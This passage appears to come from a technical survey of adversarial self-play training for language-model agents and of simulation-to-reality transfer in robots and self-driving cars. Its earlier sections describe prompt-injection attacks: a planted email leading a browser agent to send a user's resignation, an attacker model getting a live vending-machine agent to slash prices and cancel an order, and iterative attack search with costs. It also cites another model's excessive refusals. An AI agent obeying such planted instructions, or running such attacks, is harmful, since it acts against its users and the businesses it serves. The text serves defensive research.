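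*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, which uses a single model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a harmful request to get past its own safeguards and then responds to it, and a second model judges the result. The method addresses jailbreaks, but its theorem shows what self-play can guarantee. Suppose a harmful response earns a negative reward and a plain refusal earns zero. The defender can always refuse, so it can always get at least zero. At an equilibrium, therefore, no prompt can push the defender's reward below zero, because the attacker would switch to any prompt that did.

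The theorem does not establish whether training reaches an equilibrium, and it counts a response as "safe" if the judging model classifies it as safe. The proof also relies on refusal as a fallback, but refusing in response to a planted instruction would leave the user's task undone. In practice, Self-RedTeam also rewards the defender for answering harmless requests that look suspicious. Its attacks were 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, and on one jailbreak benchmark its defender was 65.5% more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker.

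OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to plant instructions for the company's browser agent. The attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. It can then revise and retest the draft several times before committing to an attack. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

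OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent, prioritising attacks that the current one fails to resist. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. By December 2025, everyone using the browser had an agent trained this way. The company described the attacks it had found but published no success rates from before and after the training.

### GPT-Red: one attacker, many defenders

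GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a language model trained to attack other models. It started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and OpenAI keeps it for internal use. One round of its self-play training has seven steps:

1. The program draws a task and chooses a defender from a population of models.
2. It selects the untrusted item that the attacker may edit and gives the attacker a goal.
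3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, observes the results and revises them. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one attack, and the program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program checks whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender completed the user's task.
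7. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates both models.

The third step trains the attacker to adapt to a particular defender. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, revising an attack after each failure worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

The validity checks limit the attacker to what a realistic outsider could do. It may change one tool response or a few unimportant files, but it cannot change the user's own instructions to the agent. Language models and ordinary code check each attack, including its length and whether it matches the tool's usual output format. If the attacker replaces an image, the new image must preserve the information needed for the user's task. This keeps the scenario solvable, as AlignADV's constraint does for traffic.

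OpenAI first tried self-play with a single defender, but the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attacker rewarded only for success gains little from exploring once one kind of attack works, so a defender trained on its output encounters little variety. OpenAI therefore added defenders that were robust to different types of attack, so the attacker had to find the particular weaknesses of each. In one experiment, an attacker trained against nine fixed defenders. The attacks it found for one defender did not always work when replayed against the other eight, which suggests that it had learned to tailor them.

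Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. *GPT-Red* calls it the largest safety training run ever documented. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. Those trained against a fixed attacker did worse, even when that attacker could refine its attacks by trial and error.

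### What GPT-Red could break

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers in scenarios from the 2025 public competition described in the first section. Both attacked GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

Part of this gap comes from being able to test drafts of an attack on the target. GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. *GPT-Red* acknowledges that people might also find kinds of attack or scenarios that GPT-Red misses.

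In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to make a coding agent reveal private data in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easier ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

The third target was a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by the company Andon Labs, talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of it and practised on a simulated copy. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals:

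- It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed.
- It had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50.
- It cancelled another customer's order.

An attack learned in simulation therefore worked on an agent in real use. This result comes from a single system, which the simulation matched closely. An outside attacker might not have such a close simulation, but one who can use a product freely could practise on the product itself.

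### Why GPT-5.6's results differ so widely

OpenAI used attacks generated by GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train several previous models. The results for GPT-5.6 range from near-perfect resistance to failure in almost half of cases.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the competition scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
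| Human attacks from the competition | None succeeded |
| Deliberately hard held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

The attacks in the first row are direct injections meant to make the model break a higher-priority rule, such as keeping a password secret. Those in the last row are indirect injections, planted in content that the agent may need for its task.

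They also differ in how OpenAI chose the attacks. The 0.05% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including weak ones. For one of the hard tests, OpenAI measured how often each attack succeeded against a model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This selection can greatly change the failure rate. For example, if a model fails against five of an attacker's ten very strong attempts and none of the other 990, its failure rate is 0.5% over all attempts and 50% on the strong ones.

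The other hard tests used unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and kept the whole agentic coding domain out of GPT-5.6's training on attacks. Some apparent failures may be scoring errors, since ambiguous tasks and unreliable labels can make a perfect score impossible.

The low figure therefore covers typical attempts by an attacker whose output GPT-5.6 had trained on, while the range of 50% to 89% covers strong attacks and new kinds of work. Neither figure shows how often a real attacker would succeed, since a real attacker could make many attempts. The tests also left out the safeguards used in products, so they may overstate the danger in practice. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 through repeated trials, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A stricter test would retrain the attacker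 against the finished GPT-5.6, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo.

*GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 for general ability and unnecessary refusals, to check that it had not merely become overcautious, and found that normal capabilities were unaffected.

### SecPO: a better standard of comparison

SecPO, published in October 2026, changes the formula behind Meta-SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), the formula that ADV-0 uses for traffic. The preferred response w carries out the user's task and the rejected response l obeys the planted instruction, so the training algorithm minimises:

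−log σ( β [ log(π(w | injected)/π₀(w | injected)) − log(π(l | injected)/π₀(l | injected)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π₀. This normally prevents the model from losing its general abilities. But the original model tends to follow planted instructions, so staying close to it on injected inputs preserves the behaviour that training is supposed to remove.

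The ideal model would respond to an injected input as the original model responds to the same input without the injection. No such model exists, but the developer has the clean version of every training example and can run the original model on it. SecPO therefore replaces π₀(w | injected) and π₀(l | injected) with π₀(w | clean) and π₀(l | clean).

For example, suppose a model's "lead" is the logarithm of its probability of giving the right response minus the logarithm of its probability of giving the hijacked one. The original model's lead is −50 with the injection and +50 without it, and β is 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used. Partway through training, the new model's lead on the injected input reaches 0, so it is as likely to give the hijacked response as the right one.

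- Under DPO, the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × (0 + 50) = 5. The example then pushes the model with only σ(−5), or 0.7%, of the maximum strength, so learning from it has almost stopped.
- Under SecPO, the quantity is 0.1 × (0 − 50) = −5, and the example still pushes with 99.3% of the maximum strength.

SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each of about 19,000 examples, an attacking language model proposes eight versions of the planted instruction. The current model responds to them, a judging model scores the responses, and the next round starts from the best version. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the strongest attack found. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. Chen and colleagues reused the attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

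They tested Qwen3.6-27B with three attackers that had not been used to train the model. One was a learned attacker, which they trained separately against each version of the model. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Attacker | Attempts per case | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | DPO with stronger attacks | SecPO with stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
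| Evolutionary search | 800 | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Tree search | 800 | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Learned attacker | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Stronger attacks and the new formula both helped. On this model, the formula accounted for more of the improvement with evolutionary search (48 percentage points, compared with 33 for the stronger attacks), but the stronger attacks accounted for more with tree search (44 points, compared with 34). The stronger attacks also contributed more on the smaller model, which trained on attacks generated against it during training. With evolutionary search, training on the stronger attacks reduced the attack success rate on that model from 89.1% to 29.2%, and adding the new formula reduced it to 12.3%.

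The training examples were simple instructions with attached text, but the protection extended to agents that use tools over several steps. With up to 800 attempts per case, attacks succeeded in 8.8% of 80 AgentDojo cases, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Although the model had trained only on text, no instructions hidden in images succeeded against it within 1,600 attempts, whereas they succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in at least 77% of cases.

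Training had very little effect on performance in ordinary tasks. The trained model completed 90.7% of AgentDojo tasks without an attack, compared with 89.7% for the original model. On AgentDyn, where agents have to change their plans according to what they read, both completed 71.7%. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the AgentDyn tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus 5.0's lower score to excessive refusals.

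The remaining attacks are a concern. The average cost of a successful attack in the AgentDojo test rose from about $6 to $35, which would not deter someone trying to get into a company's accounts. On another benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so a user who looked only at the result might not notice the attack. SecPO also assumes that the system tells the model which inputs are trusted. The model's step-by-step reasoning was switched off in the main experiments, so it is unclear how well the formula works for agents that reason at length.

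### PIPETTE: more kinds of attack

PIPETTE, published in November 2026, addresses the lack of variety that OpenAI saw with a single defender. He et al. first tested whether a more successful attacker produces better training data. They ran two existing learned attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and trained agents on the successful attacks. They then tested each agent with one fixed and two adaptive attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases. The table shows the results for a small Qwen model, including results for PIPETTE's own attacker. The last two columns give the success rate of whichever test attack worked best.

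| Source of training attacks | Training cases broken | Test attacks, after reinforcement learning | Test attacks, after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 69% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE | 71% | 20.0% | 2.5% |

PISmith's attacks succeeded on twice as many training cases as RL-Hammer's, but the agent trained against them was considerably less robust after reinforcement learning. In the other three comparisons between these two attackers, including two on a Llama model, the results differed by only one or two of the 40 cases. The experiment therefore shows that a higher attack success rate in training does not guarantee better protection, but not that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

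He and colleagues suspect that both attackers reuse a few strategies with different wording. Both already earn a bonus for variety, but it measures differences in the text, and an attacker can collect it by rephrasing. PIPETTE instead has a language model describe how each successful attack works. An algorithm reduces these descriptions to a small dictionary of basic strategies, and another model rates how fully the dictionary explains each new attack, on a scale E from 0 to 1. The attacker earns an additional reward:

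coverage reward = S × (1 − E)

An attack that uses a familiar strategy earns almost no extra reward, however it is worded, while a successful attack that uses a new strategy can earn close to 1. The program regularly adds new strategies to the dictionary, so the attacker cannot keep being rewarded for the same one.

The second part of PIPETTE is meant to preserve the agent's usefulness. In the first experiments, imitation gave better protection than reinforcement learning but reduced ordinary performance more. With PISmith's attacks, for example, the small Qwen agent completed 53.6% of clean AgentDojo tasks after imitation and 60.8% after reinforcement learning, compared with 61.9% before any training. But reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole run, so an agent that obeys the attacker and one that stops too early both get 0, although they need opposite corrections.

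PIPETTE therefore also scores each token, the small unit of text that a language model produces at each step. The developer knows where the planted instruction is, so the program can ask how likely the same token would have been if the agent had been told to ignore that instruction, and how likely if told to follow it:

token score = log( probability if told to ignore / probability if told to follow )

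If the two probabilities are 60% and 20%, the score is log 3 (about 1.1), and training makes the token more likely. The agent also learns to check for attempts to redirect it and to confirm that each planned action serves the user's request. With the full method, the small Qwen agent completed 64.9% of clean tasks, slightly more than before training.

He and colleagues then tested the complete method on larger models. The table gives the results for an adaptive evolutionary search with up to 248 attempts per case. SecOPD is an earlier defence that trains an agent to behave as it would without the injection.

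| Model and defence | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no added defence | 70.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 30.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no added defence | 92.5% | 85.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 10.0% | 82.5% | 49.5% |

PIPETTE reduced task performance very little on clean tasks and slightly more under attack. The attack success rates are imprecise because 5% is only two of 40 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. They are also not directly comparable with SecPO's 8.8% on AgentDojo, since SecPO faced a more capable attacking model and more than three times as many attempts.

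PIPETTE's attacker trains only once, against the undefended agent, so it would miss any weakness that appears only after the defensive training. Repeating the process could expose such weaknesses, but He and colleagues point out that a new attacker might succeed too rarely against the hardened agent to learn anything. An agent trained on scenarios it always fails has the same problem.

### More training or fewer permissions

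OpenAI argues that self-play lets robustness grow with computing power. Practising against a more robust model improves the attacker, whose new attacks then help to train the next model. GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios fell with each OpenAI model tested, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, as this argument predicts. But the models also differed in other ways, so the trend does not isolate the effect of more self-play.

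The argument also depends on developers having better attackers than outsiders do. OpenAI can show its attacker the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, and few criminals could afford a training run on GPT-Red's scale. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help write injections, which could add to developers' advantage. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still help, and 800 attempts on each of 80 test cases cost less than $200 with inexpensive models.

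The opposing position is that training cannot provide a guarantee, so developers should limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds. Training makes an agent less likely to obey an attacker, but tests cover only attacks that someone has thought of or a search has found. OpenAI itself writes that guarantees are difficult and that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It advises users to keep the agent logged out where possible, give it narrow tasks, and check each action when it asks them to confirm a purchase or an email.

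Restricting an agent's permissions works even when the model follows a planted instruction. If an agent that summarises email cannot send anything, a planted instruction cannot make it forward the mailbox. CaMeL, a system from the paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, extends this idea to agents that need to act. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. A second model reads the untrusted content but cannot use any tools. As long as the plan is fixed in advance, text on a web page cannot add an action to it.

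In tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of five fixed attacks on the small Qwen model from 33.3% to 1.7% without changing the model. PIPETTE reduced it to 0.5%. The two defences differed more in usefulness, with the agent completing 37% of its tasks under attack with CaMeL and 58% with PIPETTE. These averages do not measure CaMeL's main advantage, which is that it makes some kinds of damage impossible however good the attacker becomes. However, even with CaMeL, a plan that correctly looks up a price or a bank account can still receive a false one.

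Whether to rely on a strict plan or on training depends largely on how much of an agent's useful work requires it to choose actions based on untrusted content. In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to check the rating of some newly bought shoes and to buy a different pair if it is below 4.0. A plan written in advance can include that condition, but it cannot include every step needed to repair an unfamiliar program, where each error message may call for a different action. A strict plan makes an agent much less useful for such work, so the agent's safety depends more on training.

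Developers can also combine the approaches, for example by running a system like CaMeL on a model trained with SecPO. Chen and colleagues argue that their results weaken the claim that nobody can rely on a model to be secure, but they still recommend several layers of defence. Sandboxes, which confine an agent to a closed environment, have also failed, including some that people believed guaranteed security.

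## From simulator to machine: evidence from robots and road vehicles

GPT-Red could practise on a close copy of the vending-machine agent because the agent was software. Nobody can copy a road or a robot's hand as closely, so a policy trained in simulation always runs under somewhat different conditions on a real machine.

### Where simulators go wrong

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use "reality gap" for the simulation gap itself and "performance gap" for its effect on a particular policy:

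performance gap = |R(π, simulator) − R(π, reality)|

A policy can transfer well from an inaccurate simulator if its success does not depend on the inaccurate parts. However, a small gap between simulated and real performance does not show that a policy performs well. For example, a parked car has no gap because its return is 0 in both environments.

The simulation gap has many sources:

- **Physics.** Most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and simplify friction and contact. They rarely model the battery, although a drop in voltage reduces the force that a robot's motors can deliver.
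- **Sensors.** Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to each measurement. Real noise changes with distance, lighting and movement, and errors at successive moments tend to resemble each other.
- **Delays.** Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded force at once. Real motors lag behind the command, and electronics and communication links add further delays.
- **Other people.** Simulated people mostly follow set patterns with a few basic reactions. A driving policy might learn, for example, that other cars always brake when it pulls out.

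Training can make these errors more harmful, because it also reinforces tricks that work only because the simulator is wrong.

Delays can affect performance even in a simulator. Fine-tuning with ADV-0's adversary lowered the average crash rates of two planning networks, which propose a path for a separate controller to follow. The rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% for one and from 39.6% to 30.5% for the other. Both still did slightly worse than agents that steer directly, and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* attributes part of this difference to the delay between planning and acting.

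### How small errors grow

Suppose a simulated car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, but the real car brakes at only 2.9. After one second of braking, the real car is 5 centimetres further along than the simulator predicts. If both brake to a stop from 30 metres per second, the real car needs 155 metres instead of 150.

An agent that sees the obstacle approaching too fast can brake harder to avoid travelling the extra 5 metres. But this works only if the agent knows what to do in the situation the error has created. In their survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) point out that an agent's errors change what it observes next, so they can compound over time.

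Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step. If it always recovers by the next step, it spends an average of 0.1 steps in trouble during a run of 100. If it never recovers, the average is about 5 steps in a run of 100 and about 19 in a run of 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the time in trouble.

One reason to expect adversarial training to help on real machines is that it gives the agent practice in recovering after being pushed off course. This practice may help even if the adversary's attacks look nothing like the simulator's errors, but how much depends on whether the real errors lead to similar situations.

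### ADV-0's bound on real-world return

ADV-0's developers offer a theoretical argument that robustness against their adversary carries over to real traffic. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the agent's real return:

R(π, reality) ≥ R(π, adversary) − [√2 γV/(1 − γ)] × √KL

V is the largest possible size of the return, positive or negative, and γ is the discount factor. KL is the average divergence of the adversary's current path generator from the original traffic-forecasting network. The proof has four steps:

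1. The difference in return between two environments is a discounted sum over all steps. Each term is the difference in the expected value of the next state.
2. Each of these differences is at most 2V times the total variation distance between the two path generators.
3. Adding up the steps multiplies this limit by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99.
4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2).

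With γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 140V√KL. Every return lies between −V and V, so a penalty of 2V or more makes the bound useless even for an agent that scores perfectly against the adversary. So the bound can be informative only if the KL divergence is below about 0.0002. In a long training run, ADV-0's developers measured a "KL drift" of 0.27. If this is the divergence in the theorem, the penalty is about 73V.

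Much of this looseness is avoidable. The proof counts the divergence again at every step, but ADV-0 chooses the other vehicle's path only once per scene. The expected return over a scene can therefore differ by at most 2V times the total variation distance, which gives a penalty of √2 V√KL. With a divergence of 0.27, this is about 0.73V, still large but no longer useless. However, this penalty covers only the generator, and ADV-0 also selects damaging paths from the generator's 32 proposals, which moves the training traffic further from the original network.

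The assumption about reality is harder to fix. The proof assumes that the forecasting network's traffic closely approximates real traffic, which the developers call a strong assumption. It also uses the same simulator to calculate what happens in both environments, so it covers only changes in how the other vehicles move and does not cover errors in physics, sensors or delays. ADV-0's tests on recorded high-risk events have the same limitation because they also took place in MetaDrive.

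### Domain randomisation and its automatic form

The aim of domain randomisation is to make reality look like one more variation of the simulator. If ξ stands for a set of settings, such as an object's mass, the friction and the motor delay, the objective is:

maximise over π: the average over ξ of R(π, ξ)

According to He and Xu, researchers in 2017 trained a vision network only on artificial images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, others randomised mass, friction, damping and delay in simulation, and their policy pushed objects with a real robot without further training.

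In the cut-in example, suppose the simulator draws a cut-in rate between 0% and 4% at random for each run. The average rate is then 2%, so domain randomisation favours policy A. A worst-case adversary always chooses 4%, which favours the more cautious policy B.

The difference grows with the number of settings. If three settings vary independently, all three fall in their worst tenth in only one run in 1,000. An adversary that controls the settings can choose that combination every time, which can make the agent too cautious, as rectangular sets do.

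Someone still has to choose the ranges, and if they are too wide at the start, the agent may learn nothing. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced automatic domain randomisation, a form of curriculum learning that widens the ranges as the agent improves. For example, training might start with a cube of one size and add larger and smaller cubes once the robot can handle the current ones.

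Wide ranges also encourage a policy with memory to adapt. If a cube is heavier than usual, the policy can detect this from its first movements and adjust the next ones. Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs that their policies had learned to adapt at run time in this way.

More recently, developers have asked language models to choose the ranges. He and Xu describe DrEureka, a 2024 system whose rewards and ranges worked as well as those designed by people. It also taught a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball. Whether developers can rely on a language model for safety-critical choices remains open.

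### A robot hand, legged robots and a racing drone

Three well-known results from 2018 to 2023 show what simulation training could already achieve on real machines.

The first is the cube-solving hand. Akkaya and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained one network to control a human-like robot hand and another to work out the cube's position from images. Both learned entirely in simulation. According to *Cube Controversy*, the simulator varied properties such as the cube's size and mass and the friction between cube and fingers. The researchers also modified the hand, adding lights for motion tracking, rubber pads for grip and more durable parts.

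An attempt failed if the hand stalled or dropped the cube. OpenAI reported a success rate of 60% on scrambles needing 15 rotations, but only 20% on the hardest, which needed 26. If every rotation had the same independent chance of success, a 60% rate over 15 rotations would imply 96.7% per rotation and 41% over 26. The actual rate was about half that, so either the hand became less reliable during long attempts or chance affected the results.

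The hand also coped with conditions absent from its training. It could still work the cube while wearing a glove or with two fingers tied together, and OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019) describes the hand continuing while someone prodded it with a stuffed giraffe. These demonstrations show that randomisation can prepare a robot for disturbances that were not simulated, but not how much worse than usual the hand performed.

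In a 2018 experiment that He and Xu summarise, randomising the physics was not enough to make a four-legged robot's policy work on hardware. The researchers first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, then randomise only what remained uncertain. Another team replaced the usual motor equations with a neural network trained on real measurements. The team's policies worked on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal, without further training, and the robot could get up after a fall.

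*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) describes two policies trained in simulation for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The teacher policy was trained first, with exact information about the terrain that a real robot would not have. The student policy then learned to copy the teacher using only a history of measurements from the robot's own body. With the student policy, ANYmal crossed varied real terrain without any training in the real world. A related method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (2021), estimates properties of the surroundings from the robot's recent movements and adapts within a fraction of a second.

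The third result comes from Swift, a racing drone that uses only its onboard sensors. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, combined training in simulation with data from real flights. Swift won several head-to-head races against each of three human champions. The real data helped to correct for differences between simulated and actual flight, so this was not a test of simulation alone. The race wins also do not establish how reliably the drone avoids crashes.

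None of these three successes depended on a learned adversary of the kind used in RARL. They show that policies trained in simulation can work on real machines, but not whether adversarial training helps more than domain randomisation. A fair comparison would train one policy with each method, using the same simulator and amount of computation, then run both on the same physical robot. Vinitsky and colleagues compared the methods only on simulated robots, where domain randomisation with well-chosen ranges did as well as adversarial training or better.

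### Measuring the machine

Developers with access to the real machine can also spend time measuring it. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared measurement with randomisation on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with a hidden mass and length stood in for the real machine, so the experiment tested transfer from one simulator to another.

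The training simulator initially assumed a pendulum with a mass and length of 1, but the target pendulum's hidden values were 2 and 1.5. The researchers moved the target pendulum with random forces, recorded its motion and looked for the mass and length that best predicted the recordings. They then trained policies either at the estimated values or over a range around them. The table gives average returns over ten training runs, and returns closer to zero are better.

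| Measurement runs | Mass and length in training | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumed values | −771 |
| 0 | Assumed values ±50% | −764 |
| 0 | Full plausible range, 0.3 to 3 | −749 |
| 10 | Estimated values | −344 |
| 50 | Estimated values | −337 |
| 50 | Estimated values ±50% | about −516 |

Ten measurement runs helped far more than any amount of randomisation. A policy trained on the full plausible range did not do well on the actual pendulum, even though the range included the true values. A policy with memory might have done better, since it could have inferred the mass from the pendulum's response.

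In this case, a clearly inaccurate simulator was good enough to remove most of the loss. The return improved little after ten measurement runs, even though the estimates' average error was still 0.64 after 50 runs, compared with 1.12 for the original assumptions.

The experiment favoured measurement because only two numbers were unknown and both simulators used the same equations. Measuring mass and length more precisely cannot correct a simulator that has no model of a loose joint or a delayed motor. Rizvi and Tomar therefore recommend measuring what one can and randomising over the remaining uncertainty. This combination also worked for the four-legged robot in 2018.

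Results on real robot arms suggest that real-world measurements can narrow the gap between simulation and reality. He and Xu describe SplatSim, published in 2025, which replaces a simulator's usual images with reconstructions of real scenes. Policies trained in it succeeded in 86.25% of attempts on real hardware, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. In an earlier grasping system, policies trained only in simulation succeeded 70% of the time. After further training on 5,000 real grasps, they succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as a system trained on 580,000 real grasps.

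Better images do not correct errors in the physics of contact. In a 2018 experiment with cloth, a robot trained in simulation succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest task, but only about 40% of the time at folding the cloth diagonally and about 47% at hanging it up. According to He and Xu, such robots had learned to see the cloth and make the right large movements, but had not learned how the material would behave.

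He and Xu also graded one central claim from each of 185 papers on robot learning, including papers about transfer between tasks and between robots. In 145 of them, the comparison isolated the effect of what the researchers had transferred. Only 15 of these also reported how much the results varied, and none met the survey's definition of an independent replication. The survey excludes autonomous driving, and its papers are not a representative sample of the field. Still, a robot's reported success in one laboratory is weak evidence of how often the method would work elsewhere.

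### SCENGE: from a written danger to a simulated crash

In driving, a dangerous scenario may carry over to the road even if the policy trained on it does not. SCENGE provides evidence of both kinds, but from different tests. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a language model to invent a danger and then adjust the surrounding traffic to make it worse:

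1. The user describes an ordinary scene, such as a car driving across a corner.
2. The program retrieves relevant material from a small collection of traffic rules, driving-test questions and common situations that lead to crashes.
3. The language model adds one adversary, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked lorry. It specifies the adversary's position and behaviour, along with the type of road and any traffic lights.
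4. The program converts the description into code and runs the scene in the CARLA simulator with ten background vehicles.
5. It compares the vehicles' paths to find the four with the most influence on the agent and the adversary.
6. An optimisation algorithm changes part of each of those four paths. It moves the vehicles closer to the agent, to limit its escape routes, and into its line of sight to the adversary. A penalty on abrupt movements keeps the paths smooth.

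The sixth step can produce a danger that a single attacking vehicle cannot. For example, a van can create danger by hiding a pedestrian, without coming near the agent's path. However, changing six vehicles' paths caused fewer collisions than changing four, perhaps because the disorder made the agent drive more cautiously.

The altered vehicles follow fixed paths and do not react to the agent. The method also does not check that the agent could have escaped, as AlignADV does with its expert driver.

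Liu and colleagues compared SCENGE with five other generators on eight types of traffic situation. Each generator produced 800 scenarios, and three agents trained by reinforcement learning drove through them. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained one agent on each generator's scenarios and tested it on routes not used in training. The table gives the collision rates.

| Source of scenarios | Before adversarial training, three agents | After adversarial training, one agent on new routes |
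|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | 40.1% | 21.0% |
| AdvSim | 41.7% | 21.6% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 44.0% | 13.5% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 49.3% | 17.6% |
| ChatScene | 75.1% | 4.3% |
| SCENGE | 82.0% | 3.1% |

The paper's headline figure, a 31.96% higher collision rate than existing methods, is the percentage-point gap between SCENGE and the average of the five other methods. SCENGE leads ChatScene, the best of them, by only 6.9 points.

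The paper also describes the training result as a 3.1% reduction in collisions, but 3.1% is the collision rate that remained. That rate is much lower than those of the first four methods but close to ChatScene's. If the test used the ten scenarios generated for each of the two new routes in all eight situations, it had 160 scenarios, and the difference from ChatScene is about two collisions. The paper does not specify which generator produced the test scenes. If they came from SCENGE, its agent had an advantage because it had trained on similar attacks.

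SCENGE's scenarios were much less effective against LMDrive, a driving agent based on a language model. LMDrive's driving score, which combines route completion with a penalty for violations, fell from 87.7 in ordinary scenes to 80.4 in SCENGE's full scenarios. The researchers also adapted the generator to MetaDrive, where it again caused many collisions. This shows that the generator works in a second simulator, but not that an agent trained in CARLA would be safer in MetaDrive.

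### What SCENGE's real-world tests measured

Liu and colleagues tested the hardened policy on real images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They hand-picked 140 segments (2,700 images) that contained a possible danger, such as a pedestrian standing at the roadside. The policy's planned paths were 21.7% closer to the recorded path after adversarial training than before.

This suggests that the policy can use real images, but the test was open-loop, so it does not show that the hardened policy would crash less often.

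The real-vehicle tests took place on a closed road, with limits on speed and other safety measures. The researchers recreated two scenarios and ran each one 15 times. In the first, a pedestrian emerged from a hidden position, and the vehicle failed to react in time in 11 runs (73.3%). In the second, a scooter accelerated towards the vehicle as it turned left across the scooter's path, and the vehicle failed to change course in 9 runs (60%).

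These rates are imprecise because there were so few runs. The 95% confidence intervals are about 45% to 92% for the pedestrian and 32% to 84% for the scooter. The researchers hid the vehicle's appearance for commercial reasons and do not identify its driving system. They also give no failure rate for an ordinary version of either scene, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from SCENGE's additions.

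Above all, the paper never states that the vehicle used the hardened policy. The tests show that scenarios like SCENGE's can make a real driving system fail, which supports using them to find weaknesses. The tests provide no evidence that training on the scenarios makes a real car safer. Liu and colleagues left the vehicle tests out of the abstract of the 2026 conference version but kept them in the paper.

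In a survey, 30 licensed drivers also watched 40 videos of the scenarios and gave them average ratings of 4.77 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger. These ratings are a useful check for absurd behaviour, but a plausible event may still be extremely rare, and a viewer cannot easily judge whether the agent had time to escape.

To test whether the training helps on the road, researchers would need to run the same car through the same scenes before and after training. Feng and colleagues' track set-up, in which a real car drives among simulated vehicles, would allow this without putting other road users at risk. It would test the real car's brakes, steering and delays, though a simulator would still control the surrounding traffic.

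## From simulated websites and dilemmas to real use: evidence from language-model agents

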